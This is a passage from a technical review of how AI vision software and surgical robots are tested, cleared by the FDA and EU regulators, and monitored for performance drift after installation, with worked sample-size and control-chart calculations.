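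The rabbit experiment had one stop, in the fourth animal. The surgeon handed over the left arm with its joints in an awkward position, and a joint-limit safeguard halted the arm before the policy had moved anything. The surgeon finished by hand. This was a much easier test than a stop in the middle of the cut would have been.

Many designs rely on the surgeon as the final safeguard, but there is little evidence on how quickly surgeons can take over. In Yee and colleagues' study, the surgeon could take back control at any moment, but they do not report how long a takeover takes. Kim and colleagues' robot never needed a takeover. Huang and colleagues timed their alarms on replayed recordings, with no surgeon to respond.

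Even at 5 mm a second, an instrument moves 15 mm if the alarm takes one second to sound and the surgeon needs another two to understand the problem and take hold of the controls. The robot should therefore slow down or hold its position automatically as soon as the alarm sounds. The controls must also be aligned with the instruments before the surgeon's movements take effect, or the handover could jerk the instrument's tip.

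Researchers could measure how well surgeons take over from a robot by triggering failures during tests on animal organs, at moments the surgeon can't predict and after long stretches in which the robot has worked well. They should record when the surgeon first touches the controls, when the instrument is safe again, and whether the first movement helped. The first movement matters because a surgeon who takes control within a second can still injure a patient by pulling a half-placed needle the wrong way.

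## What must be shown before use on patients

Developers need several kinds of study to find the different failures of a vision system, and it makes sense to begin with those that put no patient at risk. Tests on animal organs, for example, can show how well a surgeon takes over from a failing robot, but not how often the robot would fail in living patients. US and EU law doesn't require every kind of study for every product, and much of the software described so far has been tested only on recorded video.

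### From a list of hazards to recorded video

Developers of software that colours the bile ducts during gallbladder removal, for example, should start with a hazard analysis, which is a structured list of the ways the product could hurt someone. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to trace each hazard through the events that lead to harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and then reduce the risk. The preferred remedy is a safer design, followed by protective measures such as alarms, and then by warnings in the manual, which are the weakest.

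Engineers might start with a possible injury, such as a cut common bile duct, and work backward to a label that was wrong, late or missing. Before any testing, this can expose design faults such as a screen that looks the same whether the software has found no duct or has stopped searching. It can't show how often a fault occurs, and it can't cover hazards nobody has thought of.

Bench tests measure accuracy and delay under controlled conditions. Stress tests add smoke, darkness or a knock to the reference frame to find the point at which the system fails. They can reveal a model that fails in dim light or a program that keeps drawing outlines on a frozen picture, but they cover only the disturbances engineers chose to simulate.

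External validation tests the model on patients, hospitals and equipment that were not used in its development. It can reveal domain shift, like the fall in GoNoGoNet's score on outside operations, and it can expose a model that did well only because frames from the same operation appeared in both its training and test sets. Developers should freeze the model and its thresholds beforehand, because adjusting either to suit the new videos makes those videos development data. The main weakness is the choice of videos. If the outside hospital contributes only clear recordings of routine cases, the model may pass without being tested on an inflamed gallbladder.

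### The silent trial

A silent trial runs the software during live operations but hides its output from the clinicians. If the hospital includes every consecutive patient, the trial tests the software on the bleeding, scarring and changes of plan that datasets often leave out. The software also runs on that hospital's cameras and computers, so the trial can reveal dropped frames, long delays or a colour setting that was missing from the training videos.

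Someone still has to work out which outputs were wrong. A hundred one-hour operations at 25 frames a second contain nine million frames, far too many to label by hand. Surgeons who haven't seen the software's output could instead mark the ducts in a random sample of frames, plus the last clear frame before the first clip in every operation. Checking only the frames where a monitor raised an alarm would be much quicker, but it would miss the silent failures the trial is meant to find.

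Even with careful labelling, the measured error rate is only modestly precise. If the software mislabelled the duct before the clip was placed in 4 of 100 operations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

A silent trial can't show whether surgeons would have followed a wrong outline or ignored a correct one, because nobody sees the output. It is even less informative for robots because, as with recorded video, the software's proposed movements don't affect the next image, so its errors can't build on each other.

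Hiding the output from the surgeon also creates an ethical problem, because a technician who can see it may notice that it contradicts what the surgeon is about to do. The team should agree before the trial on when the technician speaks up. Speaking up spoils the data from that operation, but that seems a minor loss.

### Supervised use and the controlled trial

In supervised early use, a few trained surgeons see the output while operating on selected patients, with the plain video beside it and agreed rules for switching the software off. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline from an international group, lists what researchers should describe in studies of such use. It does not set a standard that the software has to pass. The items include how users learned the system, where they and the software disagreed, what errors and risks to patients arose, and whether anyone changed the software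 during the study.

This step can reveal failures that involve the surgeon as well as the model, such as a colour overlay that hides the tissue beneath it or a prompt that arrives while the surgeon is controlling bleeding. It usually includes too few operations to reveal much about rare errors. The live test of a critical-view model described earlier, for example, covered 40 operations, and surgeons judged the view inadequate in only six.

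A controlled trial compares patients whose surgeons use the software with patients whose surgeons don't, preferably with the patients assigned at random. It can measure the net effect, meaning the injuries the software prevents minus the ones it causes. A surgeon who operates in both groups may use what they learned from the software when operating without it, which makes the groups look more alike than they should. Randomising surgeons instead of patients reduces this problem but requires a larger trial.

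### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of operations, and a study follows n independent operations without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To exclude a failure rate above 1 in 300, researchers need about 900 operations with no failure. With one failure, they need about 1,420 operations, and with two, about 1,890.

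A system that fails in 1 of every 600 operations, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 900 operations without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, a company must make the system much safer than the limit requires or pay for a much larger study.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half of them, 900 operations with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above 1 in 150. For silent failures, missed detection may be the more important problem, and adding patients doesn't fix it.

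The calculation also assumes that operations are independent, but results from 900 operations at one hospital are little evidence of how the software will perform at a hospital with different cameras and surgeons. The same formula can be applied to hospitals instead of operations. If the software performs acceptably in all five hospitals that try it, it could still fail in up to 45% of similar hospitals.

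### Thirty-one thousand patients

Showing that software prevents injuries takes far more patients than showing that it rarely fails. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates without and with the software. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

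To detect a fall in bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.15%, a trial would need about 15,600 patients in each group, or more than 31,000 in total. In the formula, the squared bracket is 7.84, the sum of the two variances is about 0.00449, and the squared difference is 0.00000225. The expected number of injuries would be only about 47 in the group at the 0.3% rate and 23 in the group at the 0.15% rate.

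Twenty hospitals that each remove 500 gallbladders a year would need just over three years to enrol that many patients. By then the company would probably have replaced the model at least once.

Halving the injury rate is an optimistic target. If the software cut injuries by a quarter, to 0.225%, the trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group. Randomising surgeons would also increase the number of patients needed. With 100 operations per surgeon and a correlation of just 0.01 between the outcomes of the same surgeon's operations, the original 15,600 would roughly double.

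### Measuring something easier

Developers therefore tend to measure an outcome that is more common than injury. Judging by the video audits described earlier, surgeons achieve the critical view of safety in perhaps 15% of operations. A trial could detect a rise from 15% to 30% with about 120 patients in each group, less than a hundredth of the number needed to study injuries. In colonoscopy, developers measure adenoma detection for the same reason.

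The substitute can improve while patients do worse. In an invented example, surgeons injure the duct in 32 of every 10,000 operations without the critical view and 12 of every 10,000 with it. Raising the share of operations with the view from 15% to 30% would lower the overall rate from 29 to 26 per 10,000, assuming that the view itself prevents the injuries. If the software also misled surgeons into causing 5 new injuries per 10,000, the overall rate would be 31, slightly higher than the original 29. The trial of 240 patients would still show a clear success because the share of operations with the view would have doubled.

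This happens because the critical view captures only one way the software could help and none of the ways it could do harm. A study that relies on it should also count wrong duct labels, correct decisions changed to incorrect ones, and cases where the surgeon missed something outside the coloured area.

A second problem arises when the guidance software also scores the videos. If the model wrongly accepts a certain kind of view, surgeons who follow it will produce more of those views, and the model will then count them as successes. Independent surgeons who don't know which group a video came from should score the videos instead.

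### US clearance by similarity

US law doesn't require a developer to complete these steps in order. Most AI devices on FDA's list reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. The new product can use different technology if that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

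This makes sense for a new version of a tracking camera, where a bench test can show that the error is no larger. It is less convincing when learned software changes what the surgeon sees or how much the surgeon relies on it. A navigation system can match its predicate's accuracy to a tenth of a millimetre and still add a new risk if surgeons start to assume they are safe when no proximity alert appears. FDA cleared the third version of TruDi without requiring clinical data.

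A 510(k) can include data from patients, though. SS Innovations (2026) wants to sell its SSi Mantra robot in the US for gallbladder removal. In October, it answered an FDA request for more information with data from an expanded human study. The company expects the FDA to finish its review in the first quarter of 2027.

The De Novo route is for a new kind of device that has no suitable predicate but poses a low or moderate risk. FDA creates a category for the device and sets special controls, which are requirements that apply to everything in the category. TESSA, the knee overlay, took this route, and its controls require accuracy tests in a realistic model. A later product of the same type can use the 510(k) route with TESSA as its predicate, but it has to meet the same controls, so their quality affects later products too.

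High-risk devices that fit neither route need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including a clinical study.

A white paper from SAGES (2025), the surgeons' society that ran the critical-view contest, argues that regulators designed the current device classes for products with fixed functions. This criticism is fair for software that a company can retrain every few months.

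### Changes that FDA approves in advance

Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers get some retraining authorised in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, the method for testing each one and the possible effects on safety. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed method.

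For the duct software, a plan might allow retraining on video from a new endoscope if the retrained model misses no more duct pixels than the old one, on both the new endoscope and the older ones. The plan could not allow the software to start advising surgeons where to cut instead of outlining the duct, because that would change its intended use.

The more retrained versions a company tests, the more likely one is to pass by luck. If it tries 20 versions that are no better than the original, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A sound plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh test videos for the final version. It would also need to control how the company installs the change, the step where the ARVIS Shoulder planning software went wrong, according to FDA's recall record.

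Manufacturers like the idea of these plans but want lighter requirements. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the trade association AdvaMed and the manufacturer Abbott asked FDA to prioritise its general guidance on the plans. AdvaMed also wanted FDA to align its separate guidance for AI with the general version.

### Guidance that is still a draft

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what a company should submit for AI-enabled device software. It covers the whole life of a product, including the data used to develop the model, tests in relevant groups of patients, the user interface and plans for monitoring after sale. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind companies, even when final.

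The draft was still not final in October 2026. Finishing it is one of FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI that year.

Within months, manufacturers objected that the 2025 draft was written for complex systems, and they asked for a more tailored approach for simpler ones (Eglovitch, 2025, *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance on managing AI-enabled medical devices*). They have a point, since a program that sharpens an image doesn't need the same file as one that marks the bile duct. But model complexity is a poor way to sort products, because a simple program that puts an instrument's icon in the wrong place can do more harm than a large network that sorts videos after surgery.

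FDA needs specialists who can judge the evidence that manufacturers submit. The Reuters investigation that examined TruDi also reported that current and former FDA scientists thought the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices after losing key staff. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees FDA, replied that it was looking to increase its capacity. Losing reviewers matters particularly for vision software, because excellent average scores can come from a test set of only three recordings, or from randomly splitting neighbouring frames between the training and test sets.

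### The draft for surgical robots

In September 2026, FDA released separate draft guidance for robotically assisted surgical devices. The 50-page document includes criteria for system stability and delay, control of the instruments' motion and position, visualisation, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*).

These subjects depend on each other. A delay that is tolerable for a slow camera movement can be dangerous for a fast-moving instrument, and a sharp picture is little use if it reaches the surgeon late. A useful test would run all the software and measure the time from a movement inside the body to the matching change on the screen, and from the surgeon's hand movement to the instrument's response.

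The draft excludes the robots that most need new rules. It covers systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, but not autonomous systems or those operated from a console outside the operating room, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post from Medmarc, an insurer of device companies. FDA suggests that some of the recommendations may be relevant to the excluded systems. It isn't clear from this description whether the draft covers a robot whose camera steers itself while the surgeon controls the instruments.

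Industry and patient groups have asked FDA to change its guidance on robotic surgery devices. Their requests include narrower cybersecurity requirements, better agreement with other FDA guidance, and answers to questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). In a letter of 23 November, AdvaMed urged FDA to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive (Struck, 2026, *Advanced Medical Technology Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device*).

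Adjusting the tests to the risk is reasonable, because a cutting arm can do much more damage than a camera holder. But if less prescriptive rules let each company choose how to measure delay, hospitals can't compare the results. Simulated trials are better for finding failures than for estimating how rare they are, because generated video overestimated the real robot's success rate in the suturing exercises described earlier.

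FDA scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. The announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invites manufacturers, clinicians and patients to discuss how to weigh benefits and risks. According to Medmarc, the programme also included terminology, technical questions and future policy, which suggests that FDA was still some way from setting requirements. Meanwhile, another US health agency, ARPA-H, has committed up to $175.3 million over five years to autonomous surgical robots, including some for treating strokes.

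A September 2026 executive order has federal agencies using "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, FDA's pages may contain either term, so a search for these documents may need both.

### Two laws in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. For most devices that pose any real risk, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence before the device can carry the CE mark and go on sale. Government agencies supervise the notified bodies but don't usually review each device.

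The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Duct guidance could plausibly be class IIb or III. Software that drives another device, such as a robot's arm, is in the same class as that device.

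In the EU, every manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, a critical review of the evidence on a device's safety and performance. For class III devices, this normally includes a study in patients, with exceptions for some products that closely resemble existing ones. The EU also accepts evidence from similar devices, but they must be technically, biologically and clinically equivalent, and for class III a company generally needs a contract for access to a competitor's technical file. This makes it harder than in the US to rely on another company's device.

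The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by a notified body. The manufacturer must then also manage the quality of the training data, keep logs, show that the system is accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to guard against automation bias, which the Act names. A company could hardly show this from recorded video alone, so it has a reason to study how surgeons react to wrong outputs.

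These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are:

| Kind of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the AI Act lists itself, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
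| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Medical Device Regulation still applies to vision systems in the meantime, but the delay postpones more specific requirements on data, logging and oversight. Products already on the market by the deadline are generally exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly, which gives companies some reason to launch before August 2028 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

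The AI Act also allows pre-approved changes. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes the manufacturer specified at the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification. The device regulation has separate rules on changes, so specifying them in advance under the AI Act may not be enough by itself.

The overlap between the two laws is still disputed. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list, so that most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could still add similar requirements through device law. The move would spare companies some duplicate paperwork, but it could weaken protection if the replacement rules came late or required less.

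### More trials first, or earlier access

The case for demanding more trials before sale is strongest for silent failures, because surgeons can't report errors that nobody noticed. Even when there are reports, as with TruDi and NavLock, no one can conclude much from them if the number of operations is missing. Companies also have less reason to run a demanding trial once hospitals are buying the product, and surgeons used to the software may not agree to work without it, even for a study.

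But delaying a system's use can also lead to injuries. If surgeons would use a new guidance system in 50,000 operations a year and it would halve a 0.3% injury rate, each year of delay would mean 75 avoidable injuries. By the time a three-year trial ends, the company may also no longer sell the model that was tested. And no trial of realistic size can reliably measure the rate of an event that happens once in 10,000 operations.

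According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterward, such as repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of acceptable clinical evidence, from tests on past patient data through "shadow deployment", another name for a silent trial, to prospective studies. Most of the vision systems described here fall outside the scope of FDA's paper, but their makers could want the same arrangement.

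Whether it is a good bargain depends mostly on the records. Suppose hospitals do 100,000 operations a year, half of them with software that raises the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.45%. Using the same formula as before, the time needed for an 80% chance of detecting the harm would be:

| | Every injury recorded | One injury in ten recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed, both groups together | 52,000 | 522,000 |
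| Time needed | about 6 months | more than 5 years |
| Extra patients injured by then | 39 | 390 |

The left-hand column makes early access look defensible, at least for a product that has already passed a silent trial and supervised use. But the right-hand column is probably closer to what voluntary reporting provides, and it ignores differences between hospitals that would make the comparison even harder. Early access is therefore hard to justify unless the company and the hospitals set up complete records before the first sale, including the number of operations and the software version.

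Hospitals could also receive the software in random order over a year or two. Those still waiting would be the comparison group, and nearly everyone would get access sooner than after a conventional trial. NICE's four-year permission for polyp detectors has some of the same aims, although it doesn't assign hospitals at random.

This approach suits outlines and alerts better than robots that move by themselves. A surgeon can ignore a doubtful outline, but if an autonomous robot makes a mistake while cutting, someone has to notice and take over in time. Evidence of how reliably surgeons can do that should be collected before the robots are sold, because otherwise it would come from using them on patients.

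## Finding gradual decline after installation

A trial tests a system with the cameras, patients and software version that the participating hospitals had at the time. All of these can change after a hospital buys the system. Its accuracy may then fall over months or years, even if nobody has changed the model. This decline is called performance drift.

### How an unchanged model gets worse

A new endoscope or video processor changes the image the model receives. *Gastrointestinal endoscopic image style transfer using EndoStyle* lists white balance, saturation, light intensity and lens distortion among the properties that can differ.

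An endoscopy system's image enhancement setting can affect the accuracy of diagnostic software. Jong, Kusters and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of standard enhancement settings of endoscopy systems*, reproduced the same stored images at 16 sharpness and contrast settings of one Olympus processor. A program for finding early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, detected 83% to 92% of the abnormal images, depending on the setting. A second program, which predicts whether a polyp is harmless, correctly recognised 45% to 63% of the harmless ones. Hospital technicians usually choose the setting, and many endoscopists may not know it exists. A technician who installs a new processor could therefore change the software's accuracy by accident. Retraining the first program on copies of its images at every setting narrowed its range to between 89% and 91%.

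Software updates to the processor or the detector can change how well the detector works. *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* (Troya, Sudarevic and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GI Genius on the same 101 colonoscopy videos. On average, the newer version boxed a polyp in 67.9% of the frames that showed it, compared with 50.6% for the older one. But false boxes rose from 2.75% to 3.80% of all frames, and the newer version never marked one serrated lesion that the older one had found, although the lesion was in view for ten seconds. Missing it would have delayed the patient's next colonoscopy by seven years. The update was probably an improvement overall, but a hospital that checked only the average detection rate would not have known about the missed lesion.

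A change in the mix of patients can lower the average even if the model does just as well on each kind of case. In the same test, the newer version boxed flat polyps in 61% of frames and raised polyps without a stalk in 80%. If flat polyps rose from 40% to 60% of a hospital's cases and the rest were raised polyps without a stalk, the average would fall from about 72% to 69%.

New instruments can have a similar effect to new cameras, because the model may never have trained on their shape or colour. Clinicians may also change how they work, as the eye-tracking study of endoscopists suggested. An endoscopist who has come to trust the detector's boxes might withdraw the tube faster, leaving the detector fewer and blurrier frames of each polyp.

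Neither endoscopy experiment followed a system through years of use. The nearest measurement comes from breast screening, in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). Kelly, Wilson and colleagues set an AI system's threshold on mammograms from 2016 and ran the system silently at two London screening services in 2023. It would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

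The system still ranked images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods. More likely, scores had risen for many healthy women. If the threshold is 0.30 and a normal mammogram that would once have scored 0.25 now scores 0.32, the system flags it, even though cancers still score higher. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the thresholds, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The scanner may be part of the cause. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. But the human readers' results also shifted between the two periods, so the women attending had probably changed too.

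### Comparing new images with old ones

Monitoring the images can give the earliest warning, because nobody has to label them first. Software converts each image into features, as in out-of-distribution detection, and compares a recent batch with a reference batch from training or the first weeks of use.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect changes in the images given to two chest X-ray models. The monitor measured the average difference in features between 200 reference images and 200 new ones, then shuffled all 400 into random groups 999 times. If almost no shuffle produced as large a difference, the new images had probably changed. The researchers altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and a similar monitor that used only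 the models' outputs did so in 52%.

Many of the additional alarms may have been caused by changes that didn't matter. A network's last layer calculates each output as a weighted sum of the features, so changes in different features can cancel out. If an output is 2a − b, adding 1 to feature a and 2 to feature b leaves it unchanged. Badea and colleagues made six changes that altered the features but left every output the same. The feature monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did.

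Both models fell short of the researchers' minimum accuracy on these X-rays, and the changes were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to surgical video. But the cancellation can occur regardless of these weaknesses, in any network whose last layer has more features than outputs.

The best measure for predicting harm depended on the kind of error. The average shift in the models' output probabilities best predicted declines in how close those probabilities were to the truth, while a feature-based measure best predicted declines in the models' ability to separate sick from healthy patients. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error it cares about before it chooses a monitor.

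Comparing images can also miss a real decline. If a new kind of flat lesion appears in 2 of 200 images, it will hardly move the average, even if the model misses it every time. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which used chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived, found that detecting a change in the images depends heavily on how many there are. It also found that monitoring accuracy is a poor way to detect such a change. Since the images or the accuracy can change without the other, a detected change in the images is a reason to measure accuracy, but accuracy still needs to be measured when no change is detected.

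### Watching how often the software speaks up

A hospital can also track measures such as the number of boxes the software draws per colonoscopy, the share of operations in which it confirms the critical view, or how often clinicians override it. This requires few resources, and in Kelly's study it revealed the problem within about two weeks. But such counts are noisy, and recall rates in that study varied so much from week to week that a smaller shift would have been difficult to detect.

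In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) studied software that rated mammograms from 1 to 10. They compared the whole distribution of scores at four US centres with a reference distribution. Over 36,581 records, the correlation with the reference was between 0.975 and 0.998. They concluded that the software was working as expected, but the distributions could match even if the software gave high scores to the wrong women.

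The number of boxes a detector draws can stay the same while its accuracy declines, because extra false alarms can offset missed polyps. Suppose a detector draws 40 boxes in a week, 36 on polyps and 4 on folds. If it later draws 32 on polyps and 8 on folds, the total is still 40. The count can also change when the software is working properly, for instance because the hospital has started to see more patients with symptoms.

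Clinicians' reactions are another signal that is easy to collect. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, 33 users sent 8,406 responses and disagreed with the model in 20.8% of them. A rise in that share would be worth investigating, though it wouldn't show errors that clinicians miss.

### Auditing 150 cases

To measure accuracy itself, experts have to label a sample of cases without seeing the software's output, as in a silent trial. For duct guidance, the sample could consist of one frame from each audited operation.

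If the software was right in 95% of cases at installation, the number of cases needed to detect a fall is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

p₀ is the original accuracy and p₁ the reduced one. The 0.84 again gives an 80% chance of detection. The 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, and it replaces the 1.96 used for trials because this test is only for a fall in accuracy. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the expression in square brackets is about 12.2 and its square is about 150.

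| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Cases needed | Time at five audited procedures a week |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 44 | 9 weeks |
| 90% | about 150 | 30 weeks |
| 93% | about 820 | more than 3 years |

The hospital could raise the alarm at 13 or more errors in 150. Software that is still 95% accurate would reach that number 3.9% of the time. Software that has fallen to 90% would reach it 75% of the time, slightly below the target because the alarm threshold has to be a whole number of errors.

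In the 30 weeks it takes to detect the decline, a hospital that does 40 procedures a week will see 1,200 patients, and the decline will cause about 60 additional wrong outputs. Auditing ten procedures a week would halve the delay, if experts have time to do it.

The calculation also assumes that the original 95% is exactly right. If the hospital has to estimate the earlier accuracy from its own sample, it needs about 340 cases from each period. Using the manufacturer's published figure avoids the need for the earlier sample, but the system may never have been that accurate at this hospital.

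An audit of the whole department can miss a problem in one room. Suppose one of five equally busy rooms gets a badly adjusted processor and its accuracy drops to 75%. If the other four average 95%, the overall figure is still 91%. The hospital should therefore record the room, equipment and software version for each case, and audit extra cases wherever something has just changed.

### Control charts

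If a hospital checks its accumulating results every week and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will eventually get one. Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, have limits that account for repeated checking.

The simplest kind of chart plots the number of errors in each period. In the audit above, a four-week period has 20 cases and should contain one error on average. A common rule sets the limit at three standard deviations above the average, so four or more errors would trigger an alarm. Software that was still 95% accurate would trigger it in only 1.6% of periods. But software that had fallen to 90% accuracy would trigger it in only 13% of periods, so the average wait would again be about 30 weeks. This chart is much better at detecting a sudden collapse than a slow decline.

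A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps evidence from earlier periods in a running total. To detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, it adds 0.69 for each error and subtracts 0.054 for each correct case, but never lets the total go below zero. Each number is the logarithm of the result's probability at 90% accuracy divided by its probability at 95%. If accuracy stays at 95%, the total keeps drifting back towards zero. If accuracy falls to 90%, the total rises by an average of about 2 per 100 cases until it crosses the alarm limit. A lower limit catches the fall sooner but produces more false alarms.

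Plotting a measurement such as box counts on a chart does not remove its weaknesses. A slow decline can also go unnoticed if staff recalculate the chart's limits every few months from recent results, because the limits fall along with the results. Staff should keep the limits from the acceptance test until somebody deliberately approves a change.

### What recalls show about decline

Recalls might reveal drift. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) published the most widely quoted count of AI device recalls in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. In November 2024 they matched the 950 devices on FDA's AI list to the agency's recall database. They counted each pairing of a device and a recall number as one event, so a single recall that covered three devices counted three times.

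They found 182 events involving 60 devices. The manufacturers' stated causes were:

| Cause | Recall events |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazard | 14 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 |

Their classification also had a category for changes after sale, which includes at most the remaining two. Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all 510(k)-cleared devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation were also more likely to be recalled (odds ratio 2.8).

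Early recalls suggest faults present from the start more than gradual decline. Many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall, but the survival estimates, which account for this, still show a higher risk at first. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and another 3.1% did over the next two years.

Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the recalls concerned devices used during procedures. In the newer *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) narrow this down only slightly. They found recalls for 43 of 903 devices up to August 2024, 30 of them in radiology and one in neurology, but these review panels, as in FDA's device list, don't separate out the devices that guide procedures. Devices that combined software with hardware, as navigation systems and robots do, had a recall rate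 of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

Drift could be common yet rarely appear in recall data, because a recall starts only after someone notices a fault. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls by FDA's root causes. Software design accounted for 68, and software changes or poor control of them for only 7. The 42 causes listed do not include loss of accuracy over time.

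### FDA's questions and ECRI's contract

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked about monitoring tools, data sources and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices*. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* says the agency asked specifically about performance drift and detecting changes in inputs and outputs.

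Hospitals and manufacturers gave different answers. The American Hospital Association (AHA) pointed out that FDA's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and suggested adding one for algorithm stability. It also suggested that FDA could require manufacturers to monitor their devices, with more demanding checks for riskier ones. The trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA argued that existing quality rules are enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. MDMA cited the duties to monitor feedback and handle complaints. Those duties work for faults that users notice, but they are less likely to reveal that a detector is missing a few more polyps each month unless the manufacturer also measures its accuracy.

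In November 2026, ECRI, a US non-profit that evaluates medical devices, said it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build the framework, which should measure performance over time. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. The contract could lead to shared measurements that single hospitals are too small to make, but the framework is still only a plan.

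ECRI has also extended its problem reporting network, which dates from 1972, to cover AI errors. Clinicians can report a wrong output confidentially, even if someone caught it before it reached the patient. ECRI investigates, tells the clinician what it found, and issues hazard reports to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it finds a risk. Like FDA's adverse event reports, the clinicians' reports won't give a failure rate.

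Reports also depend on people recognising errors. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for safety, quality or risk, 31% said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong, and 35% were unsure whether they had. The tools they encountered most often were programs that write clinical notes, so the survey is weak evidence about surgery.

### Testing before the first patient and after each update

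Until shared monitoring exists, the hospital has to do much of the monitoring itself, starting with an acceptance test on its own equipment. The test should cover every room, because two rooms with the same endoscope can have different processor settings. Acceptance testing can reveal basic faults as well as poor accuracy. The first functional test in the mammography study with 33 users found critical problems with how the software labelled and displayed its results.

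Local testing may also lead to a better threshold. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each type of scanner cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. A hospital might not be allowed to change the threshold on a commercial product, but it can ask the manufacturer to change it or decline to buy the product.

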